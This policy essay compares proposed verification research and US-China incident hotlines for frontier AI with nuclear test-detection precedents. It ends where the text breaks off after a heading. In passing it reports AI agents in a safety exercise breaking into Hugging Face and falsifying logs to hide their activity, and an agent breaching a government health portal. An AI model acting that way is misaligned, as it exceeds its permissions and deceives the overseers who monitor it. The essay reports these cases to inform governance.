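# Verification research budgets and incident hotlines for frontier AI, compared with their nuclear precedents

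## What verification and an incident hotline are for

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, and a hotline is a permanent direct line between governments for messages in a crisis. Both took their modern form during the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers and officials now propose versions of both for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would fund research into ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement, and would have a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. The proposals mainly concern frontier states, those whose companies or agencies build the most capable AI systems, which are currently the United States and China.

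In September 2026 the United States and China agreed in outline to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the American account of their summit quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the two countries have no treaty limits on AI to verify.

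### Secret cheating and mistaken attacks

Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power their companies may use to train new AI models. Both might be safer if both kept the cap, but each would gain most by breaking it alone and lose most by keeping it alone. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing therefore has a reason to break the cap, whatever it expects the rival to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) uses the comparison to explain why states can fail to reach agreements that both sides would welcome. *AI needs trust* (Lowy Institute, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a joint slowdown of AI development, where signatories who cannot check on each other have an incentive to assume the others are cheating and do the same.

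Some AI risks make it even less attractive for a state to restrain itself alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a careless developer anywhere could lose control of a dangerous system, a state that is careful by itself weakens its own industry and still faces the hazard from abroad. Reliable verification gives states a reason to comply, because a state that expects its rival to discover a violation also expects the rival to abandon its own restraint. Verification research addresses this fear of secret cheating.

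The hotline addresses a danger that can arise even when nobody has broken a promise. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, by accident, by acting outside its instructions or through misuse. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, were taking part in a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting relayed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated break-in by an American company's software, with falsified logs and little evidence that Washington hadn't ordered it. Such intrusions can cross borders. Australia later said that an OpenAI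 agent had breached a government health data portal.

The injured government's reaction then matters most. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, describes a chain in which one automated weapon or hacking system responds to another faster than people can step in. If the government on whose territory the incident began promptly explained that a company had lost control of an agent, and what was being done to stop it, the injured government would have a reason to wait.

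Verification and a hotline cannot replace each other. A finding on compliance is of little use in the first hours of an incident, which may not have breached any agreement. A hotline carries only what the sender chooses to say. A government that is secretly training a forbidden model will not report it over the hotline, and one that has launched a deliberate attack could use the hotline to call it an accident, so the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the message.

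### Monitoring, judging and responding

Making sure that parties keep an agreement involves three steps, usually carried out by different people. The first is monitoring, which Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on arms control bodies, defines as gathering data relevant to an obligation. Someone at the political level then judges whether the party is complying. The third step is enforcement, such as sanctions or the suspension of benefits. Ifft reserves "verification" for the judgement but concedes that popular usage also includes monitoring. Writers on AI mostly follow the popular usage. Harack and colleagues, for example, define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance.

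States monitor each other with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and which need no help from the state under observation. Seismic sensors that pick up underground nuclear tests are a familiar example of monitoring from a distance. States also agree to on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected site. The teaching text *Verification and implementation* distinguishes routine inspections, which are scheduled, from challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspicion.

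Inspectors normally report what they find and leave others to decide whether it is a violation. Under the bilateral treaties that Ifft discusses, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep inspections from becoming confrontational and partly because a sound judgement may need information from far outside the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a similarly limited role. Baker and colleagues note that it checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, which are responsible for enforcement.

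Research can improve monitoring and make judgements less disputable, but it can do much less about the response to a violation. In 2003 the IAEA's board reported to the Security Council and the General Assembly that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards obligations, and those bodies had taken no action when Ifft wrote. Better instruments would not have helped, because the board already had the evidence and had made its finding.

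### Compute, training runs and inference

Developers make an AI model by passing large amounts of data through a program and adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model this way. Inference is using a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both need compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

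Several proposals state their limits on AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would set FLOP thresholds for training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the size of a run only roughly indicates how dangerous the resulting model is, and that later agreements may have to focus on inference or on the further training that developers give a model after the main run.

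AI development needs chips, data and algorithms. Developers can copy data and algorithms onto a disk and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Harack and colleagues conclude that verifiable controls are easier to place on chips than on the other two. The scale of frontier development also makes verification easier. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which costs on the order of billions of dollars and is hard to mistake for a smaller project.

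Proposals usually cover both chips and data centres, though Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Finding a data centre also does not show what its chips are doing. Proponents of monitoring hardware acknowledge that it can miss some dangers, because better algorithms let a developer get more from the same number of chips, and a dangerous use of a finished model may need few of them.

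### Three sample rules and the evidence they need

No inspector could check a goal like "develop AI safely." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how governments can turn such goals into concrete, checkable claims. Three increasingly intrusive rules illustrate this.

A first example is a rule that the parties must declare every training run above a stated size. Inspectors would need evidence that the declarations are true and complete. To check that they are true, inspectors could use recomputation, re-running a sample of a data centre's declared work in a facility that both sides trust to see whether the results match. To check that they are complete, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, and the inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, then assess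 whether the unconfirmed remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

In a hypothetical example, a site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days (10,000 × 24 × 90). If inspectors confirm 95% of them, about 1.1 million remain unexplained. If the smallest run that must be declared takes 5 million chip-hours, nobody can have hidden one at that site. But five such sites would together have about 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough to hide such a run if a developer could link the sites efficiently.

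All of this concerns chips that the inspectors know about. To be assured that no undeclared data centre exists, they would also need records of chips from the factory onwards, satellite images and intelligence. It is hard to prove that there are no hidden sites, and Ifft warns that doubts of this kind, pressed far enough, would prevent anyone from ever settling a question of compliance. Still, inspectors cannot ignore these doubts. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating state will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If a scheme would expose nine false declarations in ten but only two hidden data centres in ten, its chance of catching a determined cheat is close to two in ten.

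An agreement might instead allow only inference at a particular site. Inspectors could check this from the cables, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to its numbers, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a connection to the outside that can carry text but is too slow for efficient joint training. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring and keep monitoring it, but would not have to read any code.

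Electricity use is another possible source of evidence. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of power draw can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from outside measurements such as power to be difficult when a well-funded state is trying to deceive. Both can be right, because training is easier to recognise when the operator hasn't disguised it.

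The most demanding of the three rules would require developers to apply a stated safeguard before they release a model widely, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with making biological weapons. Testers could try the filter through the public website, but Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise the tests and behave well for them, and that such tests would not cover copies of the model in private use. Inspectors would need evidence that the filter works and that users get the same model and filter that were tested. One candidate for providing this evidence is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and conceals each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a national intelligence service. Even perfect evidence that the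 filter was running would not show whether requiring such filters makes the world safer.

Companies and armed forces guard much of the information these checks would involve, so verification research has to find methods that produce evidence without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

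### Hotlines, notification centres and confidence-building measures

"Hotline" commonly refers to two different arrangements. The classic hotline lets leaders communicate directly during a military crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 (Puscas 2024, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). This kind of hotline may go unused for years, and a leader can use it to say anything.

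A notification centre is a permanently staffed office that exchanges notices with its foreign counterpart in an agreed format. One example is the US State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles notices under arms control agreements. Its officials can send a message without a crisis or a president's decision because the two sides have already agreed what they will report. The hard part of negotiating that agreement is setting the trigger threshold, the level of seriousness at which one government must or may notify the other.

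AI incidents could call for either a notification centre or a hotline. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger for a notice, and that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, which fits a notification centre. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, which is a job for a hotline. Tom's Hardware calls the same 2026 proposal both a "hotline" and a "notification system", though a line between leaders would not by itself supply the staff or thresholds for routine notices.

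Diplomats classify both arrangements as confidence-building measures. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs defines these as planned procedures for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, reducing military tension and building trust between countries. Its examples include hotlines and advance notice of exercises and missile tests. States adopt these measures voluntarily and need not have equal forces or even agree on how dangerous the situation is, so rivals who could not negotiate any limits can still use them. Lonergan considers the planned US-China channel a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI development and includes no means of verification or enforcement.

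Verification and confidence-building overlap more than that contrast suggests. Verification can build confidence, and Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, lists confidence in compliance among the purposes of the elaborate checks in the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms. European states also added verification to confidence-building measures. Those they agreed at Helsinki in 1975 included voluntary notice of major military activities, and the Stockholm Document of 1986 added provisions for verifying such measures.

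## Why governments would pay for verification research before there is an agreement

Advocates of early funding argue that a state will not sign a limit on AI unless it expects to catch its rival breaking it. The tools for catching violations take years to build, and companies cannot expect to earn much by building them, so advocates conclude that governments have to fund the work before there is a treaty. The United States and China have no AI limits to verify, however, so a government that funds this research today may be paying for tools that nobody will use.

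### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state has signed a limit on AI training. Breaking the limit in secret would bring it a gain, G. If its rival found out, it would suffer a loss, L, which includes any sanctions and the end of the rival's own restraint. Both amounts are relative to keeping the agreement, which counts as zero. If the rival detects cheating with probability p, the expected value of cheating is

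(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance pays when this is zero or less, that is, when (1 − p)G ≤ pL. Rearranging gives the compliance condition:

p ≥ G / (G + L).

If a state gains G = 4 by cheating undetected and loses L = 6, in the same unit, when caught, the detection probability must be at least 0.4 to deter it. At a probability of 0.2, the expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so a calculating state cheats. At 0.6 it is −2, so the state complies. Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching a violation, but a scheme that would find only two in ten hidden data centres falls short of 0.4, however well it checks the declared ones.

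The condition also shows why AI could be harder than other subjects of arms control. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive assigns G a very high value. If G is 54 and L is still 6, the required probability rises to 0.9. Heavier consequences lower the required probability. With G at 4 and L at 12, a probability of 0.25 is enough.

The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses whatever it gained. That is doubtful here, because a government that has trained a forbidden model still has the model after its rival finds out. If the cheat keeps a share k of the gain, the condition becomes p ≥ G / ((1 − k)G + L). In the first example, keeping half the gain raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, and keeping all of it raises the threshold to about 0.67. If the cheat keeps everything and the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection will not deter it. Late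 detection is therefore worth much less than early detection. In War on the Rocks (August 2026), Mark Daley compares AI monitoring with earlier arms control and asks of any such scheme, among other things, whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

### Why the tools would have to come first

A government deciding whether to sign has to estimate p based on the tools it has or can soon expect. Harack and colleagues say that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, draws the same lesson from nuclear arms control, where states often would not enter an agreement unless they could check compliance.

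Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Other agreements would need large investments to develop and install equipment. The Institute for Progress thinks that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably have to use intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It worries that crude verification tools would limit governments to crude agreements. For example, an inspector who can tell whether a data centre is running, but not what it is computing, can verify a shutdown but not a rule that bans only one dangerous kind of research.

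Private companies have little reason to close this gap. The main customers for a device that could monitor compliance with a treaty would be governments, which have not yet signed one, and the companies best placed to build the device are the ones it would monitor. The Institute for Progress says the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone, and the necessary equipment is too expensive for individual university laboratories. It also reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

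Companies have some commercial reason to pay for verification research. For example, they might want to prove to each other that none of them is training models on dangerous virology data, since any company that held back alone would be at a disadvantage. Chipmakers also already sell security features that could serve as a starting point. But a company buying protection against thieves or untrustworthy cloud providers does not necessarily need a device that can withstand attacks by the state that owns the building.

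Waiting is risky because AI may change faster than verification tools can mature. Harack and colleagues think that developing the ability to verify rules on what data centres do would take a few years, even with serious effort. The Institute for Progress cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. Companies can benefit from such predictions, and full automation may not speed up progress as much as these leaders suppose. But if the predictions are roughly right, even research that starts now could finish too late for the first agreement that governments want. The Institute expects that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

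### The people asking governments to prepare

Most of the recent calls for verification research have come from a debate about "pacing" AI, which means slowing the growth of its capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

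The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Their employers face the same dilemma as rival states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The number of signatures shows how widely people in the industry share the worry, but it is weak evidence that the worry is justified. The Institute for Progress notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its main claims, that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace development is a good response.

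The Institute then made a similar recommendation on more cautious grounds. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation but much less certainty about the consequences. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the Institute's report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They favour verification research because it should cost little, or be useful anyway, if the feared risks never appear. Their case for funding it therefore does not depend on the case for slowing down.

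Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would coordinate on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He calls the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They can check a company that lets them in, but the American and Chinese governments could not use them to check each other's laboratories unless both agreed to something similar. Amodei's plan is clearer about where international verification is needed than about how to achieve it.

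The clearest sign of interest in both the United States and China is a paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, published through the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026. They argue that verification could create more room for the two countries to cooperate on risks that cross borders. They also discuss how the two countries could research verification methods that both would trust, while acknowledging that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. Their proposal commits neither government.

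### What an unused option is worth

Governments often pay for things they hope not to need, such as vaccine stockpiles. Verification research can likewise be valuable because it gives them a choice later that they would not otherwise have. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose the research costs 1 unit, a sound, verifiable agreement is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that both governments will come to want one. If research starts now, the tools have a 50% chance of being ready in time. If governments wait until they want the agreement, the tools have only a 10% chance of being ready in time, but governments spend the money only if they want the agreement.

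- Starting now is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 − 1 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.10 × (0.10 × 100 − 1) = 0.9.

Starting now is better even though by far the most likely outcome is that the tools go unused. With the other numbers fixed, starting now stays better as long as the chance that both governments want an agreement is above about 2.4%.

The result is more fragile than that low figure suggests. If existing methods already gave a 40% chance of readiness without early research, waiting would be worth 3.9, almost as much as starting now, which would still be worth 4. The calculation also assumes that the agreement would be a good one. Someone who expects governments to write a harmful agreement, or to misuse the monitoring equipment at home, would replace the 100 with a lower or even negative number.

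### Washington's and Beijing's reasons for refusing to slow down

The evidence on whether the two governments will want an agreement is discouraging. After Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. VOA reports that Trump has also made clear he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China. If the contest has a single winner, G in the compliance condition is enormous, and any shared limit looks like a way to lose.

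Chinese objections concern who would benefit from a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes. It also accused the United States of trying to shut China out of the global governance of AI. A state newspaper's commentary is not a formal government position, but the suspicion has some basis in the proposal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei (2026) repeated this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for coordination with China on safety while "holding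 the line on export controls". The Chinese government could see this as an offer to preserve the American lead.

Neither government denies that the technology is dangerous. A Chinese standards committee has issued a safety framework that lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, but they do not place independent evaluators inside laboratories on a continuing basis. An international scheme that relied on such evaluators would therefore go beyond what Chinese law requires.

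Verification research could be useful even to governments that refuse to slow AI development. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without limiting what either could build. Each side would get warning of the other's progress and avoid some damaging surprises. Governments might accept this weaker agreement even if they rejected a cap, and it would need many of the same verification tools.

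### A leader who expects to stay ahead

Even a warning agreement may not appeal to the country leading in AI. Daley argues that if a large lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, monitoring weakens that advantage and the leader has no reason to take part. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, argues that the United States needs to coordinate with China only if China might otherwise overtake it. If China could not, Washington might be able to slow its own companies without asking Beijing for anything.

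The best argument for the leading country to fund verification research is that nobody knows how long its lead will last. The Institute for Progress estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks the most successful American policies might extend it to more than two years. A thief who copied a trained model's weights could erase much of it at once. The computing power needed to reach a given capability may also be falling by a factor of ten or more each year, which would eventually bring dangerous capabilities within reach of many developers. A leader that takes these possibilities seriously has a reason to want some view of what others are doing, and research costs little while it decides whether to seek an agreement.

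This reply holds only while the uncertainty lasts, and some advocates of verification support policies that would reduce it. The Institute for Progress wants to widen the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations with China. If Daley is right, a wider lead would also make the United States less interested in mutual monitoring. VOA reported Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A state that hopes to pass its rival soon may not want to declare how it plans to do so.

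### The trade-off between transparency and security

An agreement also has to be safe for the state under inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms agreements are rare because transparency conflicts with security. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access gives one side enough assurance without exposing the other to too much danger, and for some weapons no such level exists.

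A technology's physical form affects how severe this conflict is. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts fixed missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, immobile and distinctive, so a state can learn a good deal about them from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

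AI data centres fall between these cases. They are easy to see, like silos, but the same chips may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself. Daley points out that the inspector could also learn from these how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

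Researchers hope to ease the conflict by letting one party check an answer without seeing the secrets behind it. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving computation, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with proof that it ran the right code on the right data. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong on the website of China's Tsinghua University, similarly argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its data. The interest from authors in both countries is encouraging, but a proof about one computation gives no information about chips that the inspected state never declared.

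Daley sets a more demanding standard, which he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on their promise to ignore everything else. He regards it as conjecture that any system could meet this standard against a hostile state. An analyst can learn more than intended from even harmless-looking records by combining them with satellite images, power use and hiring data. A government must also consider what a future AI system might infer from records that its rival stores today. Funding research is a reasonable response to this uncertainty because only testing can show whether the separation works, though the tests may show that it doesn't.

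### Why better detection can make agreement harder

Better instruments may also lead to demands for even better ones. Daley expects advances in AI analysis to detect more violations but also to unintentionally expose more secrets. Measures to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. Negotiators faced a version of this problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven.

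The compliance condition offers a partial answer because it shows how much verification is enough. If 0.4 is enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government does not need 0.9. An opponent can still dispute the inputs and claim that the gain from cheating is 54, not 4. Better instruments cannot settle that dispute, because it is about the strategic value of AI.

More sensitive instruments may also produce more false alarms, and these weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose a state that keeps the agreement nonetheless faces a false accusation with probability f and suffers the same loss L. Keeping the agreement then has an expected value of −fL, and the condition becomes

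p ≥ (G + fL) / (G + L).

With G = 4 and L = 6, a detector that catches 45% of violations and raises no false alarms is good enough. A new detector that catches 55% but raises a false alarm against an honest state 30% of the time is worse, because the false alarms raise the required detection rate to 58%. A research programme that counted only the violations caught would record this as progress. The programme would also have to measure false alarms, and governments would have to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm before punishing anyone.

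### Research as a way to postpone a decision

A politician who does not want an AI agreement can fund research and say that the matter is being dealt with. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives this worry some force by arguing that simple verification methods could already work. Inspectors could sit alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand, which would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. If that is correct, the obstacle to an agreement is a lack of political will, which more research will not fix.

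The claim is more persuasive for sites that inspectors can enter than for sites they don't know about. The methods are also intrusive, which creates a conflict between transparency and security. A government that might accept a sealed device reporting one fact could refuse to let a rival's inspectors question its engineers. Research into less intrusive checks can therefore make it easier for governments to decide on an agreement.

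A research programme could still delay an agreement by making governments less willing to negotiate. In the illustrative option calculation, starting research early was worth 4 and waiting was worth 0.9. Waiting would become the better choice only if the programme cut the chance of governments wanting an agreement from 10% to below 3.8%. If the research were less useful, a much smaller drop would be enough. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by starting talks on possible terms while the research continued.

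### Tools that only one side trusts

Verification research can succeed technically and still fail if only one country believes the results. China would have good reason to suspect a hidden back door in a monitoring chip designed under an American defence programme, and the United States would have equally good reason to doubt readings from a device that Chinese engineers could open and alter. The compliance condition depends on each government's own estimate of p, and a device that a government distrusts adds little to that estimate.

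The obvious remedy is to involve both countries in the research, as Shih and colleagues suggest. The Institute for Progress proposes a more modest start, with the United States and China using their new AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each would accept and whether the two governments or a third party should operate them. It also proposes competitions with prizes for teams that break mock agreements without being caught. Both countries could more easily trust a device that had survived attacks by experts from each of them than one backed by its designer's assurances.

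Joint research between rival countries carries risks, so Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of subject as important in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Engineers who help design a detector learn what it can't detect, and a government planning to cheat could use that knowledge. Each country would therefore want a second source of evidence that its rival did not help build. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies learn to locate large foreign concentrations of computing power on their own, using satellites, intercepted communications and records of chip sales.

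## How nuclear test detection was researched and became a monitoring system

In 1959 the United States began funding a large research programme on how to detect underground nuclear explosions, although no treaty yet limited them. Governments did not agree to ban all nuclear tests until 1996. That ban is still not in force, but the network for monitoring compliance is already running.

### The Geneva experts and their one explosion

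By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had made a test ban a serious diplomatic subject. The Soviet government wanted to ban testing first and arrange controls afterwards, while the American government wanted controls first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides meet to study the technical questions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter but eventually agreed to the meeting. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958.

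*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the experts saw few problems with detecting tests in the air or under water, because sound waves and radioactive debris from such tests travel a long way. A deep underground explosion keeps its debris in the rock, so only the shaking of the ground can be detected from a distance. The experts had records of just one such explosion, Rainier, which the United States had set off in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day around the world produce seismic waves of similar size.

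The experts accepted only one method for telling explosions from earthquakes, which used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every distant station should first record an upward jolt. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations should first record a downward jolt. With small events, however, the background trembling of the ground often hides the first jolt.

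The size of the network depended on how small an explosion governments wanted to identify. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. The conference settled on a plan by William Penney, head of the British delegation, for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, that might be secret tests. The sites of these events would have to be inspected, but the experts could not agree on who could order an inspection.

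### Two readings of the same data

In October 1958 the United States conducted more underground tests in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. Three months later its negotiators announced that the Geneva network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling. Soviet officials asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. Verification researchers should expect the same complaint, because they have to study cheating.

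Seismologists from both sides met in Geneva in November and December 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows that they divided by nationality over instruments, theory and statistics. One dispute concerned how the seismic magnitude M of an explosion depends on its yield Y in kilotons:

- American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

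For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference matters because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. The American scientists concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists put the number at 3,000.

Later measurements that Richards and Zavales cite give a magnitude of about 3.9 for a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, roughly halfway between the two claims, although the magnitude scales may not match exactly. At what became the main Soviet test site, in East Kazakhstan, the figure is 4.45. Even the Soviet formula, the more optimistic of the two, therefore underestimated the magnitude at the place where the United States most needed to detect tests. The difference comes from the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves, and nobody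 could have measured it in 1959 because the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for nuclear tests, but Richards and Zavales say the number turned out to be about zero.

### Project Vela began before the treaty

In March 1959 a White House panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research effort to improve detection. It outlined budgets of about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. Until then, national support for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year.

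On September 2, 1959, the Secretary of Defense assigned research on nuclear test detection to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a small office now called DARPA. According to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear weapons, was not an option because its leaders bitterly opposed any restriction on testing. ARPA issued its first order for the programme, called Vela, in October 1959, and the government announced the programme in May 1960.

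The original purpose of the Vela programme was to help make a complete nuclear test ban possible. It was almost four years old when governments signed the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its largest part dealt with underground tests, which the treaty allows. DARPA's *Vela*, a page in the agency's online timeline, nevertheless presents the programme as support for that treaty.

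Vela had three parts. Vela Uniform covered underground explosions, Vela Hotel developed satellites to watch for explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Sierra used instruments on the ground to look for explosions at high altitude.

Accounts of the early spending on Vela differ. Bates's *Vela Uniform*, a conference abstract from January 1961, put the underground part at $10 million in its first fiscal year and a rate of about $66 million in the second. The ARPA history gives lower figures for Vela as a whole. Later figures come from the State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* and, for seismology alone, from the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

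| Year | $ million | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 8 | All of Vela | ARPA history |
| 1961 | about 40 | All of Vela, added to the first budget request | ARPA history |
| 1962 | about 68 | All of Vela, estimated from its ratio to another programme | ARPA history |
| 1964 | 51 | ARPA research on better monitoring | State Department |
| 1965 | 62 | The same, as proposed | State Department |
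| 1970 | 31 | Seismic research and arrays | National Research Council |
| 1979 | 8 | Seismic research and arrays | National Research Council |
| 1987 | 16 | Seismic research and arrays | National Research Council |

The National Research Council puts all spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $2 billion at today's prices. Spending at the rate Bates reported would have used up that sum in just over three years, so that rate cannot have lasted. ARPA's seismic budgets from 1970 to 1987 totaled another $262 million. These totals leave out the satellites and, from 1970, the cost of running the Air Force's own monitoring service.

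### What the money bought

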